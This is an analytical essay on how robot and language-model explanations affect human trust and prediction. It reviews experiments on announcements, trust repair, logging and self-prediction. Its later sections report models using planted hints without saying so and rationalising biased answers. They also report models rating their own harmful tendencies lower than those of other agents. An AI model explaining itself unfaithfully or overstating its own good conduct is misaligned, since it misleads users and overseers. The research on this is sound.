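Zhu compared the conditions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. For trust, the Bayes factor was 7.8 between silence and announcements alone, and 42 between silence and announcements with reasons. It was only 1.3 between the two kinds of announcement, too close to 1 to show whether the reason made any difference. Several participants found the announcements with reasons wordy and unnecessary.

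These messages correspond to the "before" column of the table of lane-change messages, so the experiment shows what a robot gains by speaking before it acts, but not whether it would gain less by speaking afterwards. Together with the result from Du and colleagues, the experiment suggests that a good part of the benefit of an advance explanation may come from the announcement itself.

Even that is uncertain, because three of the trust questionnaire's 14 items asked how often the robot would provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people. A silent robot will score badly on these. A difference of about 39 percentage points on each of the three would produce the whole gap between silence and plain announcements if the other 11 items did not change. Zhu does not report the items separately, so some or all of the extra trust may just reflect that the robot talked.

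The monitoring times avoid this problem, but a drop in them doesn't necessarily mean that people thought the robot more capable. People spent less time watching the robot when it gave reasons than when it was silent (Bayes factor 23), although the analysis of all three conditions together was inconclusive. Some participants said they turned around less because the robot had already told them what they would have looked to find out, which is a practical benefit of announcements.

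### A robot guide dog

Announcements matter more to people who cannot see. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot that guides people by a rigid handle. A language model turned the robot's data into spoken comments of at most eight words. Twelve people followed the robot along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

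| Condition | Information given to the language model | Interval between comments |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | Nearby obstacles | 3 seconds |
| Obstacles and route | Nearby obstacles and the planned route | 3 seconds |
| More frequent comments | The same, with a longer history of camera images | 2 seconds |

Average trust was 3.81 out of 5 when the robot mentioned obstacles and its route, and 3.49 when it commented more often. This difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.063). Even if it is real, it is weak evidence about the value of announcing the route, because the robot did so in both conditions. Comparing the first two conditions would test this, but the paper reports no average trust score for obstacles alone. Satisfaction with the explanations rose from 3.30 to 3.74 when the robot included the route, but that difference was also no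 longer significant after correction.

Satisfaction and trust were correlated at 0.949, which Young and colleagues treat as evidence that better explanations are critical for trust. But the two questionnaires overlap. The trust questionnaire, adapted from the same 14-item scale that Zhu used, also covers whether the robot provides appropriate information, and the satisfaction questionnaire covers how informative its explanations are.

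The participants' comments help explain why announcements might build trust. People liked hearing about an obstacle and then how the robot would get around it, and they reported trusting the robot more once it had done what it said. Each announcement made a prediction that they could check a few seconds later, which an explanation of a past action does not.

Sighted participants found the most frequent announcements excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Two people are too few to support a conclusion about blind users in general, but the difference is a reason to run a larger study. It also suggests that testing guide robots on sighted people wearing eye masks could lead designers to make the robots too quiet.

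Both of these participants also liked how definite the robot sounded, and one said it "wasn't guessing". But the robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and its software failed to detect walls and support beams, which some participants bumped into. If a robot sounds equally sure of everything, its user cannot tell which announcements to rely on.

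## Explaining a failure or a refusal

People have the most obvious reason to ask for an explanation when a robot lets them down, as viewers in Han and Yanco's study had when they saw the Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup. Researchers call attempts to regain trust after such an event "trust repair". The usual methods are explanations, apologies, promises and denials.

### A missed explosive or a calculated risk

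In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students, most of them Dutch, play two military missions in a computer game. Each student played a scout who had to search an area thoroughly and quickly while following a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a four-legged robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the rest. An experimenter in another room controlled the partner in both cases, but the students with the robot believed it acted on its own.

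During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner admitted that it had advised the student wrongly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said it had chosen to recommend the quickest route because they were losing time. In both explanations, the partner acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

The students rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity from 1 to 5.

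| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence all rose significantly after the error explanation, although ability regained only about a third of what it had lost. After the choice explanation, ability rose, integrity barely changed and benevolence fell further. The pattern was the same for the robot and the human.

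Kox and colleagues conclude that both explanations repaired perceived ability, but they had no comparison group whose partner stayed silent. The students gave their last ratings after walking on for a while without another explosion, which may have been enough to restore perceived ability. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people watched videos of a robot at work and then bet on either the robot or a coin toss. Successes after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology or explanation. Kox and colleagues' benevolence ratings are better evidence that explanations matter, because they moved in opposite directions for the two explanations after the same explosion.

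The drop in perceived benevolence was arguably justified, because the choice explanation revealed that the partner would put speed before the student's safety. That is useful to know before the next mission. The rise in perceived ability after the error explanation is harder to justify, since the partner had just admitted that its sensor was too weak for its main job. Some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The daughter would be unwise to make the same distinction if the care robot missed a fall because its camera was poor.

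The experiment did not measure reliance, because the students had to follow their partner whatever they thought of it.

### A refusal with a good reason

A robot may also disappoint someone by refusing a request. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when the player needed it, then returned 30 seconds later. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot could not come right now because it had to help someone evacuate the building first. The robot had to do this in both versions of the game, but the players could not see the evacuation.

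| Message | Trust before the refusal (1 to 10) | At the refusal | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. By the end, however, players who had received it had regained 98% of the trust they had lost, compared with 51% for the others, and the groups' final ratings differed significantly (p = 0.026).

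Like the partner in the military game, this robot had deliberately put something else before the participant. People may find it easier to accept being put second to someone in a burning building than to a schedule. But the two games differ in many other ways. For example, the firefighting robot delayed its help, while the military partner led the student towards an explosive.

The word "first" may also have helped. It implied that the robot would come afterwards, and the robot did, so players could check part of the explanation against what happened. "I'm busy" didn't imply that the robot would come later. It is also rather rude, and a politer refusal without a reason might have produced some of the same benefit.

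A longer questionnaire gives less support to the explanation. Average trust fell by 6.35 points out of 100 in the "I'm busy" group and by 5.79 in the other group. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two falls differ by about half a point.

### Trust as a high or low state

In the military and firefighting games, people rated their trust. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, instead inferred it mainly from what people did. They analysed 16 people who played a hospital game with 60 rounds. In each round, the player either sent a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control, and also did a counting task. When it worked alone, the robot succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave one of four kinds of message:

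- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it, but a staff member had cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that the mistake would not happen again
- a denial, such as that somebody had given it the wrong room information.

The researchers' model treats trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. In the high state, people sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and on 91% of complex ones. In the low state, they sent it about half the time. After each round, the person moves between the states with a probability that depends on what happened:

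| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| The person steered the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

Suppose a nurse has to send the robot on its own twice, and it fails the first time and succeeds the second. If she starts with high trust and gets a short explanation, her trust is still high after the failure with probability 0.83. The success keeps it high if it is high, and restores it with probability 0.21 if it is low:

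0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.21 ≈ 0.87

With a long explanation, the result is 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.21 ≈ 0.79. If the nurse starts with low trust, the long explanation does better, giving 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.21 ≈ 0.29, while the short one gives only the 0.21 that comes from the success. By these figures, a robot should choose the long explanation if the chance that her trust is high is below about 53%, and the short one otherwise.

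A success restores low trust twice as often as the best message does. But the nurse sees the robot succeed on its own only if she sends it, and people with low trust often don't. In the model, she has no chance of regaining trust in a round where she steers the robot herself.

The exact probabilities deserve caution because they rest on few failures and the paper gives no margins of error. Even if the 16 people had sent the robot alone in all 960 rounds, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the four kinds were equally common. The model then divides those failures between high and low trust, so a probability of 0.10 could reflect a handful of cases.

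The long explanations also reported that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it, and Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that this may be what reassured people. A fairer test of length would compare two detailed explanations, only one of which mentioned a repair.

Denial preserved high trust best, probably because it shifted the blame. The researchers advise against it when the robot is at fault. A company that chose its robot's messages only to preserve trust would have a reason to ignore that advice.

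### Admitting a fault, naming its cause and warning of it

When a robot explains a failure, it usually also admits that something went wrong, and the admission may account for much of the explanation's effect. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve shape puzzles with a real one-armed robot. The robot sometimes froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Afterwards, it said nothing, apologised and said something "might have gone wrong", or named the fault and apologised.

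When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it apologized, vaguely or specifically, than if it said nothing. Trust did not differ significantly between the two apologies, even though the robot also corrected these mistakes when it named them. Neither apology made a significant difference after a freeze. The specific apology may have added so little partly because people could already see that the piece was in the wrong place.

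According to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people felt better about an interaction after a robot apologized but only partly regained their belief in its reliability.

Naming the cause should matter more when people can't see it. In an older experiment, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to fetch a screw and put it in a tray. The researchers emptied the screw bin, moved it or put the tray out of reach. Each participant saw the robot respond in three ways, one per video:

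| Response | Example | Mean trust (1 to 7) | Correct cause when the tray was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a failure | It could not complete its task | 3.66 | 33% |
| Explains afterwards | It could not pick up the screw because it could not detect it | 4.08 | 39% |
| Warns beforehand | The bin is empty, so it will not be able to pick up the screw | 4.47 | 81% |

All three differences in trust were significant. But as in the experiments on self-driving cars, the explanations differed in both timing and content. The robot that warned people had "assumption checkers", small programs that monitor the conditions a task depends on, such as whether the tray is within reach. The robot that explained afterwards could identify only which step had failed. With the same checkers, it could have given the same cause a few seconds later, and the experiment doesn't show whether the delay alone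 would have reduced people's trust.

A warning still has a practical advantage, because a co-worker can refill the bin before the robot reaches into it. The checkers could also help answer some what-if questions, because a list of the conditions a robot checks shows users, before the work starts, some of the situations in which it will stop.

### Where a truthful account comes from

LeMasurier's robot built its explanations from its own program, but in most of the other experiments, researchers wrote the explanations, and some of these were untrue. For example, the smudged lens in the hospital game did not exist. A robot needs a record of a failure to explain it truthfully.

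Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft standard for such a recorder, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call it ethical because they think it would be irresponsible to use social robots without one. The box stores sensor readings, movements and decisions, each with a date and time. They suggest recording movements about every two seconds and camera images every ten. Each decision has a numerical code and, optionally, a reason in words. The care robot's entry for 8:25 might contain the code for calling the nurse and the words "no response to two reminders".

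When the box is full, new records replace the oldest ones. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. If the daughter asks about the call ten hours later, the box must still hold the last 18,000 two-second records. If the robot had a car's recorder, the morning's records would have been overwritten before the nurse arrived.

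Answering her also creates a design problem, because the box is supposed to receive data from the robot without affecting what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a robot breaks this rule if it consults its own box to answer a why-question. A separate program could answer her from a copy of the records, without giving the robot access to the box.

Few people could find an answer in thousands of raw log entries. In *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, Kunze, Gunes and colleagues propose a system that finds the relevant facts and uses a language model to put them into words. In their hypothetical example, an investigator asks about an injury and learns that somebody entered the robot's workspace at 10:29 and that the robot's arm registered unusual forces at 10:34. Those two entries suggest that the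 arm hit the person, but do not prove it. Kunze and colleagues admit that it is difficult to guarantee that the language model will reason correctly from the facts it receives.

Other systems give a language model the log more directly. The system in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) answers questions using descriptions of what a robot can do and what it has done in the past five minutes. This would suit someone who asks right away, but not the daughter, who asks in the evening. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes other systems that search a longer log for the relevant parts, because a language model can handle only a limited amount of text at a time.

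If the robot never recorded a reason, a search can't find one. The draft standard lets a robot leave the reason blank, and a neural network that turns images into movements may not produce a reason to record. A language model can still write a plausible one, which is more dangerous than a blank because the listener can't tell that it is a guess. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method for explaining an agent's decisions using only the situations it was in and what it did. The method first builds a simpler representation of the agent's behaviour, then has a language model use that representation to explain the decisions. This greatly reduced the number of invented statements, but as with the board-game robots, the explanations may not give the real reasons.

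A log also omits anything the sensors missed, which is often what matters after a failure. If the robot did not detect a fall, its log may show nothing unusual.

### When the fault is still there

Restored trust may be undeserved if the robot still has the same fault. In the hospital game, the robots kept failing a quarter of the time, even after saying that a mistake would not happen again. Players may not have blamed any particular robot for the repeated failures, because each round introduced one with a different name.

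The game's scoring shows what this trust was worth. Players won 50 points when the robot delivered the medicine alone, lost 100 when it failed and won 30 if they steered it themselves. Sending the robot alone was therefore worth an average of

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points.

A player who cared only about the score should have steered the robot every time, because sending it alone would have been worthwhile only if it succeeded about 87% of the time. The score didn't account for the effort of steering, but under the game's rules, a message that restored high trust led people towards the worse choice.

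A what-if answer could help here. Suppose the care robot misses a fall in a dark hallway and explains that its camera could not see well enough. That explanation remains true even if someone has since replaced the camera, but the replacement changes the honest answer to the daughter's question, "What would you do if she fell there tonight?" With the old camera, the robot should say that it would probably miss the fall again, which ought to lower the daughter's trust. With a new one, it can say that it would call the nurse, and the daughter can test this by lying down in the hallway. This works only if the robot takes its camera's limits into account instead of assuming that it would notice the fall.

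No experiment seems to have tested what-if answers as a way to repair trust. The closest is *What If It Is Wrong*, by Karli, Cao and Huang (2023), which tested a promise about the future. The researchers analysed data from 38 people who pretended to cook two recipes with a robot arm that handed them one wrong ingredient per recipe. After the second mistake, the robot either explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour or said, "I will make sure to do better next time." The promise repaired trust better than the explanation.

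The explanation was more useful than the promise for predicting the robot's behavior, because people learned from it which mistakes to look out for. The robot made its promise without saying what it would do differently, and the session ended before anyone could see whether it kept the promise. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) found that a robot that broke a promise lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. An answer to a what-if question would have to be more specific than a promise, and it could be bad news.

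Some evidence suggests that a robot can be candid in advance without destroying trust. Kox and colleagues report that in one of their earlier studies, people generally trusted an agent more when it stated how certain it was, as in "I detect danger with 80% certainty", and their trust fell less when its advice turned out to be wrong. They also suggest testing the effect of a robot revealing its priorities before a mission. A student who knew from the start that the partner would choose speed over safety could have objected before the explosion.

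To test what-if answers directly, researchers could have a robot fail and explain the failure to every participant, then let half of them also ask what it would do next time. They would need to fix the fault for some people in each group and leave it for the rest. If the answers calibrate trust, people who ask should trust the repaired robot more, and the faulty one less, than people who heard only the explanation.

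## Using explanations to predict what a system will do next

If the daughter learned enough about the robot's policy from its explanation of the call to the nurse, she could predict what it would do after a fall, and the robot would not need a what-if function. Researchers can test this by showing people explanations, then taking the explanations away and asking people to predict what the system will do in new cases. Some of these experiments also measured trust, so we can check whether the explanations that raise trust are the same ones that help people predict.

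### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, taught a Baxter robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. It learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors, and it chose its actions by combining two models. A symbolic planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. A neural network used the forces on the robot's gripper to predict what a person would do next. The combination opened bottles significantly more often than either model alone.

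The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups. Everyone watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. Four groups also received explanations. One saw the planner's steps live, one saw the forces live as colours on the gripper, and one saw both. The fourth read a sentence at the end of each video about why the robot had succeeded or failed, for example that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each.

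Participants then rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanations and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from a list of eight.

| Explanation | Mean trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
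| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Seeing the planner's steps, with or without the forces, significantly raised people's trust in the robot and the accuracy of their predictions. The text summary also significantly improved predictions (p = 0.036), but people given it trusted the robot slightly less than people given no explanation.

Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust. This is hard to accept, because someone can correctly predict that a robot will drop a bottle without trusting it to handle one. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved, since every group had seen the same robot succeed once and fail once.

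The planner display may have helped mainly by naming each action as it happened. It is hard to see on video whether a gripper is pushing on a cap, so people without the display may not have known what the robot was doing. The new attempt also used the same bottle, so people could do well by remembering the order of the steps. This is like predicting how the care robot will respond to a third missed dose after watching it deal with two, which doesn't tell us whether the daughter could predict its response to a fall.

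### Better predictions without more trust

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tested predictions about a program that had learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II by trial and error. The researchers drew a diagram of which things in the game affect which others, and software estimated the strength of each link while the program trained. To explain why the program took one action instead of another, the software compares their effects. One explanation was that the program built supply depots instead of barracks because it needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

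The 120 participants watched five clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask why the program had taken an action or why it had not taken another. All the participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next action in each. For four clips, participants could predict the action from a single chain of causes they had already seen, with different numbers. For the other four, they had to combine chains.

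A correct prediction scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1. People who had received the causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, compared with 8.53 for those who had received none (p = 0.006). They got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, compared with 4.2. People who had received an older kind of explanation, which named only something the action was likely to increase, averaged 8.97, hardly better than those who had received none. People did slightly worse on the four new combinations than on the familiar chains.

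The groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were in the program, or in how predictable, reliable or safe they thought it was. People with causal explanations had become better at predicting the program but did not rate it as significantly more predictable. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the program before they trust it, or that the program may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't trustworthy, it is good that the explanations did not make people trust it more.

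This method can only help people predict a system if the diagram describes the system well. In a test of this, the causal model predicted the actions of six trained programs. Its accuracy was about 95% for StarCraft II but only 57% for a simulated two-legged walker, which makes continuous movements instead of choosing from a few actions. Of the six, the walker is most like a physical robot, so the StarCraft II result may not apply to physical robots.

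*A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* (Milani, Moll and colleagues, 2023), a later study, measured only opinions. It used software to work out most of the diagram from data. Its explanations also include forecasts, such as that a simulated taxi will finish with a score of 10 if it drives north and 7 if it drives west. Thirty students rated these and other explanations, including Madumal's and a bare statement of the taxi's action.

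The students rated both kinds of explanation as much more trustworthy and predictable than a statement that gave no reason (p < 0.001). They also rated the new explanations higher than Madumal's on both qualities for a why-question, but neither difference was significant for a why-not question. Each student saw all the versions, which probably made the one without a reason look worse by comparison. In the StarCraft experiment, each person saw only one kind.

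Milani and colleagues did not ask the students to predict anything, and a rating of "predictable" is a poor substitute for testing predictions, as the StarCraft experiment shows. The forecasts can also make a weak reason look exact. In another of the paper's examples, the software's explanation for pushing a cart to the left was a forecast final score of 100.034 instead of 100.025.

### A test for explanations in words

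Robots increasingly speak through language models, including some that answer from the robot's logs. Researchers therefore need a way to check whether a language model's explanations help people predict it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed a test called counterfactual simulatability:

1. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation.
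2. She reads a related question and predicts the model's answer, if the explanation gives her enough to go on.
3. The researchers put the related question to the model and compare its answer with her prediction.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled people about what GPT-4 would say next.

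The test produces two scores. Precision is the share of the predictions that match the model's answers. Generality measures how varied the related questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

Both scores leave out questions that the explanation doesn't help with. Suppose a care robot that uses a language model says it would call the nurse if the woman missed her morning pills, "because skipping any of her medicines could harm her". The daughter considers four more questions:

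| Would you call if she... | Daughter's prediction | Robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| missed her evening pills? | Yes | Yes |
| missed her heart pills? | Yes | Yes |
| refused her eye drops? | Yes | No |
| fell? | Cannot tell | Not counted |

Two of the three predictions match, so precision is 2/3, or about 0.67. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in both, ignoring common words such as "would" and "her". The first two questions share "call", "missed" and "pills" out of five different words, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Each shares only "call" with the third question, out of seven different words, so those similarities are 1/7, or about 0.14. The average similarity is about 0.30, so generality is about 0.70.

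The question about the fall affects neither score, so an explanation could have perfect precision and still not cover the situation the daughter worries about most. The test also compares her prediction with what the model says. When the question is about bacon, the model's answer is the behaviour being predicted, but a robot can say it would call the nurse and then not call.

Chen and colleagues measured a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would give about 50%. These models are now old, but it may still matter that people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). Training a robot to give explanations people like might therefore not make it any easier to predict. This also counts against Papagni and Koeszegi's proposal to judge a robot's explanations by their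 plausibility, at least if the aim is prediction.

### More confidence and hardly more accuracy

Unlike the 2023 study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared how well people and language models predicted a model's answers with and without an explanation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each produced two kinds of explanation, step-by-step reasoning before the answer and a justification after it.

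The researchers also varied how they produced the related questions. They used language models to generate three sets. They made the other four by changing a premise of the original question, swapping a word, making a word like "all" stronger or weaker, or adding background facts.

Twenty-eight volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly, predicted GPT-4's answers. They had to choose yes or no every time.

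| Related question | Example of the change | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed premise | Would Mount Fuji stick out of a sea 4,000 metres higher? | 36% | 40% |
| Swapped word | "A car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker word | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
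| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Although the explanations barely improved people's predictions about GPT-4, they raised average confidence in those predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

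People did worst on questions that changed a premise, which are the ones most like "what would you do if she fell?" Even with an explanation, they were right less often than chance. Hong and Roth describe cases in which the explanation did not cover the new condition, so people had no rule to apply. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question.

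The language models used as judges seemed to benefit much more. Across all the explanations, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the judges, unlike the people, could decline to predict, and the researchers counted this as wrong.

This rule accounts for a large part of the difference. When GPT-3.5-turbo judged GPT-4's answers, explanations raised its overall accuracy from about 44% to 74%, averaged over the seven sets. They also raised the share of questions it answered from 53% to 84%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84% to 86%. It might have got many of the additional questions right without explanations if it had been required to guess, as the people were.

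Hong and Roth's results support the claim that explanations sometimes help people predict what a system will do when the explanations state a rule. This is weaker than their own conclusion, that explanations consistently improve predictions by both people and language models. The language models' yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so a company can't rely on a language model to check whether users will understand its robot.

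### Asking a model what it would do

The daughter could skip the explanation and ask a language model what it would do. Researchers have studied whether models have "privileged access", information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same evidence.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this and related work that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are, but not that they are aware of how they process information. The same paper describes a less encouraging test, in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would apply,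 which a person asking a robot about a new situation often needs to know. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

Other experiments found no advantage. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that affects how random their word choices are. Each model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature. The same model and others then made that judgement from the prompt and the sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

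*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. The training substantially improved each model's predictions about itself. But when each was trained on the same kind of information about the other model, it predicted that model as well as that model predicted itself.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine sets of situations. One set measured, for each subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer after a user objected. Others covered discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three more capable ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without extra reasoning.

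The researchers then correlated each model's behaviour with predictions from several sources. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions matched the pattern of behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated to it.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its record in other cases | 0.19 |
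| An outside model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

When the models had only a description, their predictions of their own behaviour were almost unrelated to what they did. More information helped, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking the model about itself. The models' predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). The three more capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the study could have missed a small improvement.

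When a high rate would be harmful, the models also predicted rates for themselves that were about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that nobody should be reassured when a model states that it "would not" do something.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Binder's. Binder's models were trained to predict themselves, and they predicted specific features of single answers. Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested models without such training, and asked about tendencies across many situations. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models improved at the narrow kind of prediction they had practised. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

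In another experiment, researchers gave models random preferences, and the models then reported them accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the possibility that the models stored a fact about their preferences during training, without observing how they make decisions. The daughter may not care where the robot's answer comes from, as long as it is right. But a stored fact, like any earlier answer, can go out of date when the maker retrains the robot.

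### Explanations that misstate the cause

A model can also be wrong about what it has already done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a model's instructions. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. In related tests, models that gave biased answers generally rationalised them without mentioning the bias.

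The same survey cites experiments, published in 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

Such an explanation leads to wrong predictions when the cause it leaves out changes. Suppose a language model controls the care robot, and its instructions mention that a nurse is on duty until nine. The robot calls the daughter at 8:25 because the nurse is about to leave, but it tells her that her mother missed two reminders. The mother did miss them, and that sounds like a good reason to call. The daughter would then wrongly expect a call at 8:25 on a day when the nurse works until noon.

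Researchers can detect this by changing the suspected cause and running the model again. If the robot stops calling when they remove the note about the nurse, the note mattered, regardless of how the robot explained the call. The daughter can't run this test from the explanation alone, because nothing in it suggests that the nurse's hours are relevant.

### When the voice and the controller are separate

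In many robots, a language model generates the speech while other software controls the actions. Even if the model could describe its own workings perfectly, it could not describe the robot's policy unless the robot gave it that information. If the daughter asks what the robot would do after a fall, the model might answer "I would call the nurse at once" because that is what people expect of a care robot.

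That answer is correct for the five-line policy, but a model with no access to the policy would give the same answer even if someone had deleted line 1. The daughter therefore learns from it about care robots in general, much as the answers in Blandfort and Pawar's study were mostly about AI assistants in general.

The maker can avoid this by having the robot's simulator or causal model do the calculation and using the language model only to translate the question and the answer. To check that the answer depends on the policy, the maker could ask the same question of two versions of the robot, one with line 1 and one without. If both answer that they would call the nurse, the answer is useless as evidence, even if it sounds sensible.

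The problem is harder when the language model also chooses the robot's actions, because there is no separate policy to consult. One approach is to present the imagined fall as if it were real and see what the model does. Blandfort and Pawar tried a version of this by writing new scenarios from descriptions of their tests and measuring how the models behaved in them. The results were poor predictors of behaviour in the original tests, with an average correlation of 0.14, although the correlation was 0.56 for one set of situations.

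So a robot may respond differently to a real fall than to an invented one if the details differ. To answer the daughter's question, the maker would do better to test the robot on many realistic falls and record the results. The language model could then answer from that record: "In tests, I called the nurse after 46 of 50 falls, and the four I missed were in the dark."
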